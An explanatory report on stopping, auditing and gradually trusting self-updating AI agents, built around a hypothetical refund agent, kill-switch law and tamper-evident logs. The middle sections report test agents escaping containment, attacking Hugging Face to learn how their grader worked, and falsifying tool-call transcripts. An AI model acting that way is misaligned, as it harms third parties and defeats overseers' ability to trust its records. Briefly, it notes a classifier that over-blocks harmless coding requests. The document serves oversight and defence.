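On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on July 1. The public had used Fable 5 for three days before losing access for 18 full days.

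In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to some future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had also agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for those models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland.

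### What counts as enough evidence

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to how the government had made the decision. In its statement, the company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything, because every current safeguard has some such weakness.

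Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade bypasses and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack would then take, and how easily someone could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work.

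A common scale would be better than an unexplained letter. But Anthropic wrote the draft after losing a dispute over this question, and a high score would hurt the companies that would apply the scale. An outside evaluator would have to do the scoring, or at least repeat it, before anyone could rely on a low score as a reason not to stop a model.

### What a sudden stop would cost the shop

If the refund agent had run on Fable 5, its 2,000 daily claims would have gone to clerks, who need about three minutes for each, or 100 hours of work a day. Two clerks working eight hours each could handle 320 claims a day, so the backlog would have grown by 1,680 a day. After 18 days, about 30,000 customers would have been waiting for up to $1.2 million in refunds, so a queue for clerks is a poor safe state for a stop this long, though it is a good one for an afternoon.

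Anthropic's other models kept working, so most customers could have switched to one of them. Switching is riskier for an agent that updates itself, because its notes and skills were developed with one model and may affect another differently. A note that says to "use judgment" on late claims might make one model cautious and another generous. The shop should keep a fallback version already tested with a second model, ideally from a different company. It doesn't have to retest the fallback every night. A frozen copy with last month's memory and a limit of $20 a refund would handle many of the claims, and clerks could handle the rest.

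Business customers should also settle some of this with their suppliers in advance. TechTarget advises technology chiefs to consider covering intervention in their contracts, even before any law requires it. The shop could ask how much notice it would get before a withdrawal, which older model would remain available, and who would tell it when service would return.

A stop can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. Organizations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix security holes lost access to it for two weeks because the government feared that attackers might gain similar abilities through Fable 5. These organizations were the first to regain access, which suggests that officials recognized the problem.

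### Copies that nobody can recall

The June suspension shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model, which customers use over the internet, worldwide within hours. It worked because every request passed through services where Anthropic could refuse it. If customers had held their own copies of the weights, they could have kept running the model despite the letter to Anthropic. One contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* raises this objection to kill switches in general, arguing that people copy and modify model weights until no single company can reach every copy.

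The objection holds for weights that are already public, but a switch can still be useful for the hosted models that many businesses use. The objection is also a reason to settle the question of stopping before a developer publishes a model's weights, since nobody can settle it afterwards.

The refund agent's memory, skills and workflow are stored in the shop's harness, not with the model's developer. If the developer withdraws the model and the shop connects another, the note that water damage claims need no photo will still be there, and the new model may follow it. Only the operator can remove what a self-updating agent has learned outside its weights, so a stop ordered by the developer leaves it in place.

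### What the law requires today

The EU's AI Act contains the most specific general duty to make AI stoppable. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

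For example, the maker of an agent that ranks job applicants would have to build the stop, and the employer would have to authorize someone to use it. If that person found the agent marking down applicants over 50, the employer would have to suspend it. These duties, like the Act's others for high-risk systems, don't apply yet.

Perez criticizes the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, what evidence a suspension requires, or when the system may start again. The first criticism is a little harsh, since the deployer has to give its overseers authority and national regulators can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system. The other two are fair. For example, the Act gives an employer that has suspended its ranking agent little guidance on what it must prove before switching the agent back on.

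In the United States, Perez finds no AI-specific law or order that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. An executive order issued the week before the Fable suspension addresses the risks of the most capable models but explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new ones. The government had to use export controls instead, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that lawyers questioned whether those can govern access to a model. In Britain, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* calls the legal grounds for ordering a shutdown "muddled and fragmented". A member of Parliament has proposed an amendment to deal with the risk.

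Governments can also get much of what they want by asking, which leaves the company with no order to appeal. At the White House's request, OpenAI initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of partners approved by the government. The company said this shouldn't become "the long-term default" (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### The AI Kill Switch Act

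A bill before the US House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create an explicit power to order a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. Congress had not enacted it by early October. Its main terms are:

| Subject | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at cloud prices |
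| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| Ability to stop | Companies must be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down |
| Reporting | A report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning of a serious incident |
| Emergency orders | The department may order proportionate action once it determines that such an incident has occurred |
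| After an order | The company preserves the weights and operating records, notifies users where practicable, and confirms that it has complied |
| Appeal | A petition to the department within 48 hours, a decision within five days, and a request for court review within 60 days of the order |
| Fines | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the government would have no switch and no direct access to the company's servers. Officials could check compliance through audits and inspections. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would take two weeks' revenue for each day the company defied the order, though the fine would matter much less to the largest developers.

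Incidents that count include sabotage of a shutdown order, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. "Loss of control", meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, also counts. One example in the text is a system that changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorization. That would cover a self-updating agent that found a way to raise its own spending limit, provided the system and the company were large enough.

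The sponsors describe a graduated response, in which the department might first slow a system down and only later shut it off. The House bill is weaker on this than its summaries suggest, because it only requires the department to consider making companies build tools for the milder steps, such as throttling a model or moving its users to an earlier version. Without those tools, an order could easily turn into a total shutdown, as it did in June.

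The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the incident that drew attention to the bill might not qualify under it. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, though, and a lawyer could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the open internet. The text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why it doesn't settle the point.

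A company under an order would have to preserve its model's weights and operating records. For an agent like the shop's, those might not include the memory notes and skill files that caused the trouble. By the end of the 15-day reporting period, an agent that updates every night could also be 15 versions past the one involved in the incident. A better rule would require the company to preserve the whole agent as it was at the time of the incident.

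### The case for the bill and the case against

Supporters argue that a reliable stop lets companies use powerful systems with more confidence. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," says Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in the press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. This is a good argument for making developers build a stop, but a weaker one for letting the government operate it, since a car's driver controls the brakes. The better argument for giving the government that power is that a developer may be slow to withdraw a profitable model its customers depend on, even when the people at risk are outside the company.

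The most serious objection is that officials could misuse the power to order a stop. Read literally, the definition of lost control has no minimum level of harm. Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits, a goal that Cursor never intended, and a hostile official could call a similar fault in a larger company's model a loss of control. The order would have to be proportionate, but the first appeal goes to the department that issued it, and the order stays in force during the appeal. If the department doesn't reply within five days, the appeal fails. The company can then go to court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling.

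The risk is plausible. When the June order arrived, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply-chain risk after a failed contract negotiation. The two disputes may have been unrelated, but customers couldn't tell because the government didn't give its reasons.

Even so, the bill would limit the government more than export controls did in June. The bill's list of incidents doesn't include a bypass that researchers found in testing, so the department couldn't have used the new power against Fable 5. The company would also have had a fixed route of appeal, and Congress would have received a report giving the grounds for the order. But the bill wouldn't repeal the export-control powers, so a future government could still use them instead.

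Dependence is a harder problem, because if hospitals and power companies rely on a model, stopping it could do more damage than the fault. The headline of a Washington Examiner op-ed, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), takes this worry to its extreme. That is an overstatement for a switch that the developer operates, but anyone who gained control of the switch could interrupt every service that relies on the model. The bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. Tested fallbacks would reduce that risk more than any change to the wording of an order.

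### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also tried to measure what usually happens when AI causes harm, starting with about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Perez fixed the coding rules in advance. Two language models from different companies then read each case separately and recorded whether anyone had stopped the system, who did so, and, if no one had, whether a stop would have been possible. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for the analysis, no one stopped the system.

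The loss of some 190 incidents along the way affects the overall figure only modestly. If all of them had involved a stop, the share without one would still be 69%, and if none had, it would be 83%. The selection of events is a bigger concern. The database probably contains too few successful stops, because a fault that an engineer stops in the first minute rarely makes the news. It also contains many cases in which there was little left to stop, such as a fake video that someone had already made and shared. The 80% therefore describes publicly reported harms, and an operator can't use it to estimate how often stops fail.

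The finding about causes is less certain. Where a stop was possible but absent, the models classified what was missing as legal authority or technical capacity. For harms involving information, money or society, such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear legal authority to do so. For physical harms and for agents, technical capacity was usually missing.

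Two language models made these judgments about events that never happened, using reports that may not describe how the system worked. Both models may also have overlooked the same things. The result would be easier to trust if engineers and lawyers checked a random sample of the cases.

The finding about agents fits poorly with Perez's broader claim that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem. If the finding is right, a law that only let officials order a stop would do little for agents, because the operator often couldn't carry out the order. Perez's proposals account for this by including a duty to maintain a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent. They would also create emergency powers over computing infrastructure and give regulators and independent evaluators access to the evidence. Few current rules go that far. Of the 40 laws, policies and other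 instruments Perez examined from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when the system may run again.

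## Keeping logs that show what the agent did and which version did it

By the time the shop discovers a wrong refund, the agent may be several versions past the one that paid it. The current version has a different memory, so it would be guessing at the earlier version's reasons. Ordinary software logs mostly record actions and errors, since engineers usually know which release was running. Because this agent changes every day, the shop needs an audit log that records both what the agent did and how it changed.

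### What to record for each action

The harness should write the log, because an agent's own account may be wrong or incomplete. Suppose that on Wednesday the refund agent pays $40 to a customer who falsely claims that a lamp arrived soaked. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Time | Wednesday, 10:42:07 |
| Agent | Refund agent, copy 2 |
| Version | 7c1e…a9, in service since Wednesday morning |
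| Input | Claim 48213, "The lamp arrived soaked", no photo |
| Memory and skills loaded | Note 118 and the damage claims skill |
| Tool call | Refund $40 to the card used for order 90577 |
| Result | Success, payment company's transaction 5526 |
| Approval | None needed for refunds under $50 |
| Person responsible | The head of refunds, who set that limit |

The version is a hash, a fingerprint that the harness calculates from the agent's prompt, memory, tools and workflow and from the harness's own settings. Ouroboros's software takes the same kind of fingerprint of each proposed change. The shop can use the hash to check that a saved copy is the right one, but it can't rebuild the agent from the hash, so it also has to keep a copy of every version that handled claims. If the memory and skills take up 5 MB, a year of nightly copies needs less than 2 GB. The shop can't hash the weights of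 a model that another company hosts, so it has to record the supplier's name for the model version and trust that the supplier hasn't changed the model under that name.

Nobody approved this refund individually, so the entry records the rule that allowed it and the person responsible for that rule. Without that person's name, entries marked "none needed" for approval would leave nobody responsible for most of what the agent does.

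The harness records each refund before sending it and adds the result afterwards, so when a call has no result, staff know to ask the payment company whether the money moved.

### What to record for each update

The log also needs an entry for every change to the agent. This one covers the note that the agent loaded for the lamp claim:

| Field | Entry for the update |
|---|---|
| Time | Written Monday, 23:14; in effect from Tuesday, 09:00 |
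| Version before and after | 41d0…3e, then b82f…10 |
| What changed | New note 118, "Water damage claims need no photo" |
| Source | Twelve of Monday's claims, listed by number |
| Proposed by | The nightly review |
| Test results | Replay of 300 past water damage claims, no additional wrong payments |
| Approval | A clerk, Tuesday, 08:51, one of 30 approvals in six minutes |

The shop should also log rejected updates. If the agent proposes the same exemption every night, a reviewer may eventually approve it, and staff would want to know that it had been rejected nine times before.

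### Following the refund back to its cause

With both entries, staff can trace the refund in a few minutes. The action entry leads to note 118, and the update entry for that note leads to the twelve claims, which staff find came from honest customers with soaked parcels. Chen and colleagues recommend naming the step at which information took on a new role. Here that step came on Monday night, when a report about twelve parcels became a rule for every customer.

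The trace also shows two faults outside the agent that deleting the note would not fix. A rule that new customers could exploit passed the replay of old claims, and the clerk had an average of 12 seconds for each update.

The log shows that the agent loaded the note, but not that the note caused the refund. To check, staff can restore Wednesday's version on a copy and run the lamp claim ten times with the note and ten times without it. If the agent pays every time with the note and asks for a photo every time without it, the note is almost certainly the cause. If it still pays without the note, the damage claims skill may contain the same rule. Staff can run this test only if the shop saved the version and the exact input.

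### Making the log hard to alter

Neither the agent nor anyone who might want to hide a mistake should be able to edit the agent's log. The simplest protection is to send each entry to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be changed or deleted. The agent never holds that account's password. Someone at the shop still administers the storage and could alter the log, so the shop also needs a way to detect changes.

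A hash chain provides one by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of entry *n* is

h_n = H(h_(n−1), n, contents of entry n)

where H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. To check the log, software recalculates every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that doesn't match.

SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash that multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the refund in dollars, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from zero.

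| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 3 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 40 |
| 2 | $45 | 3 × 40 + 45 = 165 | 65 |
| 3 | $20 | 3 × 65 + 20 = 215 | 15 |
| 4 | $35 | 3 × 15 + 35 = 80 | 80 |

Suppose someone changes the second refund from $45 to $5 to hide a wrong payment. The calculation for entry 2 now gives 25, but the log contains 65. If the person replaces 65 with 25, the third entry's hash should be 95, but the log contains 15. To remove every mismatch within the log, the person has to recalculate all the later hashes, which changes the last one from 80 to 20. Anyone who kept a copy of the original 80 will notice.

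The toy hash is easy to cheat, because changing the refund to $145 would also produce 65. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

The copy of the latest hash has to be kept where the shop's staff can't change it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if the operator runs the log alone, everyone else still has to trust the operator. If the shop sent the latest hash to its accountant every hour, a dishonest administrator could rewrite only the entries made since the last copy, about 83 requests at the shop's usual rate. The outside copy would also show if someone had cut off the end of the log. Checking the log alone would miss this because the remaining entries would still match each other.

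These methods are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta, who used them to establish when documents existed. Schneier and Kelsey later designed a way to protect log entries on a machine that an intruder might take over. The machine replaces its secret key as it writes entries and destroys each old key, so the intruder can't forge earlier entries.

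A Merkle tree lets an outsider check a single entry. Software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, represents the whole log. A day's 2,000 refund entries take 11 rounds. If a customer disputes a refund, the shop can hand over that entry and 11 hashes, and the customer can combine them and compare the result with the root that the accountant holds, without learning anything about anyone else's claim. The proof stays small even for a huge log. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 KB of proof.

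### Actions that never reach the log

A hash chain can reveal later changes to a log, but not events the harness never recorded or entries that were false when it wrote them. If the harness had failed to record a $49 refund between entries 2 and 3, the chain would still end in 80 and match the accountant's copy. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

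*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The paper also explains that one genuine entry can prove that the agent broke a rule, but a log that shows no violations proves compliance only if an independent record would have revealed any that occurred.

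The payment company's statement already gives the shop such a record for refunds. Each night, software can match every payment on the statement with an entry in the log. A payment without an entry means that the log is incomplete or that something is paying customers outside the harness, and either is serious enough to stop the agent. The statement doesn't cover emails or customer data, so the shop needs similar records from its mail server and database.

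### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is an unusually good test of what logs can do, because three organizations published accounts of how they pieced it together. OpenAI was testing its agents at the time on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. The technical report from OpenAI gives these dates:

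| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI staff to agents using an internal service as a message board; the on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| July 5 | A second alert leads to repairs, and cyber tests resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
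| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face noticed the attack when software that sorts security alerts with a language model linked several of them. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, and advises others to have one ready before an incident.

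The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Comparing records linked the agents to OpenAI. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The shop can make such matching easier by logging identifiers that other organizations also keep, such as transaction 5526.

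*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face built the timeline from its own logs and from agent logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used. The company inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

A separate investigation by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, reached a different conclusion about the motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the software that scored them worked. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they had access to the agents' written reasoning. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board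 and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR's account of the motive is probably better, because it is based on what the agents wrote as they worked, while Hugging Face had to infer motive largely from actions. But OpenAI's own report still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

### What the investigators could not establish

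The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If matching every payment is impractical, the shop could test its own log the same way. If it found entries for all 100 payments in a random sample, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 3% were missing.

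In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record of a tool call differ from what actually ran. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" instead returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. It also couldn't rule out that agents had deleted messages, because some had gained administrator access before OpenAI copied the board.

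OpenAI, however, reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, and neither report establishes whether they do. Either way, this is another reason to take results from the system that carried out the action, as in the stand-down drill.

The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 in computing credits to have AI agents do most of the analysis. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysis also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it might not have noticed if the model had lied.

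### What agent products disclose

Customers of most agent products would have much less to investigate with. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewed public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025:

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Give detailed records of actions, with visible reasoning | 10 |
| Give summarized reasoning without detailed records of tool calls | 6 |
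| Offer no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| Document a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Work autonomously with no documented way to stop them | 4 |

Some business platforms can stop all agents at once but can't stop just one. Outsiders also have trouble identifying agents from their own logs. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests so that websites could verify their source, and six agents made their traffic look like it came from a person using a browser.

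These findings concern documentation, so an agent with no documented stop may still have one. Staufer and colleagues asked the developers to correct the entries, but only four in 30 gave substantive comments. A business choosing an agent should therefore ask the supplier whether it can export a full record of tool calls, and whether each entry in that record identifies the agent's version.

### Record-keeping under the EU's AI Act

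The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. These duties take effect with the other postponed high-risk rules.

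Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events matter. The article doesn't mention protecting logs against tampering.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough for a self-updating agent. The agent could save a note in January and still use it to make decisions in October, after the operator had deleted the record of where the note came from. The operator should keep the log entry for an update as long as the agent still has the note or anything derived from it.

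Article 73 requires a provider investigating a serious incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An agent that updates itself could make such an alteration overnight without anyone intending it, so the provider would have to pause the agent's learning and save the version involved in the incident.

### Reading the log, and what to leave out of it

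A log can't prevent harm unless someone acts on it in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its agents were breaking out of their test environments. The staff who handled the June 27 alert had found the message board two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see its significance. The information was available but had no effect, as with Knight Capital's 97 emails.

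OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it reached this conclusion.

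Even a small operator can produce too many log entries for one person to read. If each refund request produces eight entries, the shop logs 16,000 a day. Storing them would be cheap, but reading them at ten seconds each would take a person 44 hours. The shop should have software check every entry for specific faults, such as a refund without a matching claim, and have clerks read a random sample of complete cases to find faults that the software misses.

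A detailed log also collects addresses, card details and complaints that customers never expected the shop to keep. *aiAuthZ* encrypts private content and puts only its hash in the chain, so the operator can later erase the content and still verify the chain. A plain hash of a card number offers little protection, though, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The shop should add a random secret to each item before hashing it, and erase the secret along with the content. Passwords and access keys should never enter the log.

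The agent's written reasoning is worth keeping because it can reveal intentions that a list of actions might not. Agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about deceiving the scoring software. But written reasoning can also omit things that influenced a decision. The refund agent's reasoning might state that the lamp claim "meets the policy" without mentioning note 118, so staff would still need to rerun the claim without the note to see whether it affected the decision.

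Reasoning and transcripts become less reliable if the agent learns that they affect its score. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scoring software would read them. If the shop's nightly review rewarded convincing explanations, the refund agent could learn to write better explanations for bad refunds. The review should judge each refund by the clerks' findings and the payment company's records, and leave the agent's reasoning for investigators.

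## Deciding when the agent may act with less supervision

The shop can also use the log and the clerks' findings to decide which of the agent's actions people still need to check. Checking every request would take clerks 100 hours a day, so most shops will want to check fewer. They need rules for when they can stop reviewing requests and when they must start again.

### Permission for actions instead of agents

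An agent's overall error rate can hide large differences between its tasks. Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 claims a day, of which 1,900 are for less than $50 and average $30, while the other 100 average $230. It wrongly pays ten claims in each group. Its overall error rate is 1%, but it gets 0.5% of small claims and 10% of large ones wrong, and the errors cost $300 and $2,300 a day. With a single permission for the whole agent, the shop would have to either let it pay large claims unchecked or have clerks read 1,900 small claims a day to prevent $300 of losses.

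Let *p* be the chance that an action is wrong, *c* the cost of the error, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of one review. Reviewing the action is worthwhile when

p × c × d > r

If a clerk earns $20 an hour, a three-minute review costs $1. A clerk who catches 80% of errors saves the shop an average of 12 cents on each small claim and $18.40 on each large one. Clerks should therefore check every large claim but only a sample of the small ones.

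This calculation uses average costs, so it doesn't suit errors that money can't repair, such as a leak of bank details. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six agencies from five countries published in May 2026, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. It also recommends that a person approve any high-impact action beforehand, and that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

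For the shop, the classes might look like this:

| Action class | Worst likely error | Can the shop undo it? | Most freedom the agent should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | It reads the wrong order | There is nothing to undo | No review |
| Refund under $50 to the original card | A $49 loss, possibly many times | Sometimes | Review of a sample |
| Refund of $50 or more to the original card | A $3,000 loss on a sofa | Sometimes | Approval of each refund |
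| Refund to a different card or account | Payment to a thief | Rarely | Approval of each refund |
| Email a customer's bank details | Fraud against the customer | No | Forbidden |

The harness has to assign the class, using the total for the whole order. Otherwise the agent could pay a $90 claim as two refunds of $45 and avoid the clerk.

### Four stages of supervision

Each action class moves through up to four stages:

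| Stage | What happens | Clerks' time for 1,900 small claims a day |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The harness records the agent's decision without carrying it out | Depends on how many decisions clerks compare |
| Approval of each action | The agent proposes a refund, and the payment waits for a clerk | 95 hours |
| Sampled review | The agent pays, and clerks check a random 5% the same day | About 5 hours |
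| No review | The agent acts, and only software checks the result | None |

The sample has to be random, and the agent must not be able to tell which claims are in it. Its size determines how quickly the shop finds a fault. If a bad note lets through 100 false claims a day, a 5% sample will contain about five of them and would miss all of them on 0.6% of days. A 1% sample would miss all of them on 37% of days. The shop could also hold small payments until the evening, so that clerks have time to cancel any they find are wrong.

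Refunds should probably never reach the last stage, because software is unlikely to catch a slow fault such as the photo rule.

### Conditions for moving up

Before small refunds move from approval to sampled review, the shop might require all of the following:

| Condition | Requirement for refunds under $50 |
|---|---|
| Measured error rate | No material error in 3,000 reviewed decisions, and ordinary mistakes below 1% |
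| Cost of the worst error | The harness refuses larger refunds and allows at most ten a minute |
| Reversibility | The shop can absorb a wrong payment, and a clerk can reopen a wrongly refused claim |
| Tested stop | The agent has passed a stand-down drill since it last gained a model, tool or permission |
| Working logs | Clerks find a log entry for each of 100 randomly chosen payments |
| Named owner | The head of refunds has accepted the risk in writing |

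The shop has to define a material error before it starts counting. Material errors might include paying the wrong person, paying the same claim twice, or ignoring a written rule such as the one about photos. An ordinary mistake would be a misjudgement, such as paying for a lamp that the customer had dropped. The agent will make some ordinary mistakes, and 16 in 3,000 would still rule out a rate above about 0.8%.

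If the agent makes 3,000 decisions without a material error, the rule of three puts its material error rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The agent could still make almost two material errors a day. Each would cost less than $50, so the daily loss would be under $100, compared with $1,900 a day for having clerks approve every small refund. A single material error in the trial would raise the number of decisions needed for the same bound to about 4,700.

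The shop receives 3,000 small claims in just over a day and a half, and the agent must not update itself during that time. Otherwise, the version that started paying claims without approval the next morning would have made none of the reviewed decisions.

A day and a half is also the minimum, because reading 3,000 decisions takes 150 hours, or more than nine working days for two clerks. The permission applies to the version they are checking, so that version has to stay frozen until they finish. The clerks can read shadow decisions while the incumbent serves customers, and the shop can then use a canary release to see how customers respond. Large claims arrive at only 100 a day, so collecting the same evidence for them would take 30 days, and a bound of 0.1% would still be too loose when a sofa costs $3,000.

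### Which updates cancel a permission

A permission covers one action class and one version of the agent. An update should cancel the permission if it could change the decisions the permission is based on.

| Later change | Effect on the permission for small refunds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's preferred language, saved in a fixed field | None | It can't affect who gets paid |
| A rule that sends more claims to clerks | None | The agent makes fewer payments on its own and no new kinds |
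| A rewritten skill for reading couriers' tracking pages | Canceled for claims that use the skill | Other claims still run on the same instructions |
| A note that water damage claims need no photo | Canceled for water damage claims | It changes who gets paid |
| A change in how the agent chooses which notes to load | Canceled for all small refunds | Any claim may now run on different instructions |
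| A new model or new weights | Canceled for all small refunds | Any decision may change |
| The shop starts selling second-hand phones | Canceled for claims about phones | The agent is the same, but its record doesn't cover these claims |

The harness can enforce most of this table. It fingerprints everything that can influence a payment, except fixed fields such as language, and compares the result with the fingerprint of the version that has the permission. If the two differ, the new version's refunds go to a clerk.

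The old version keeps its permission, so the shop can leave it in service, frozen, while gathering evidence on the candidate. That way, clerks don't face 1,900 extra claims every time the agent writes a note. Each candidate needs its own evidence, which is another reason to combine changes that affect payments into one candidate a month.

### What moves an action class down

Moving a class to less supervision should require evidence and a person's decision, but the harness should be able to move it back to closer supervision at once. A single material error would be enough to trigger that, as would a payment without a log entry, a failed stop drill, a monitoring outage, or the owner leaving without a replacement.

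Ordinary mistakes need a threshold. With 95 small claims in the daily sample and an error rate of 0.5%, three or more mistakes would turn up by chance about once in 80 days. If the true rate rose to 5%, three or more would turn up on about 86% of days.

The Australian Signals Directorate also advises operators to reduce an agent's autonomy and access after failures, but this can be hard for a busy agent. Two clerks can check 320 claims a day, so they couldn't approve 1,900. The shop's best option is usually to restore the last version that had the permission. That won't help if the old version has the same weakness, such as when fraudsters find a new trick that fools both. In that case the shop could lower the limit for refunds that don't need approval from $50 to $20 and let the other claims wait.

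### How the published schemes compare

Several organizations have published schemes for increasing an agent's freedom step by step, but none of those below gives a number for how reliable the agent must be.

The six-agency guidance recommends phased deployment and "graduated autonomy" but doesn't name the stages. It is the most cautious of the schemes because it advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading might exclude an agent that handles card payments.

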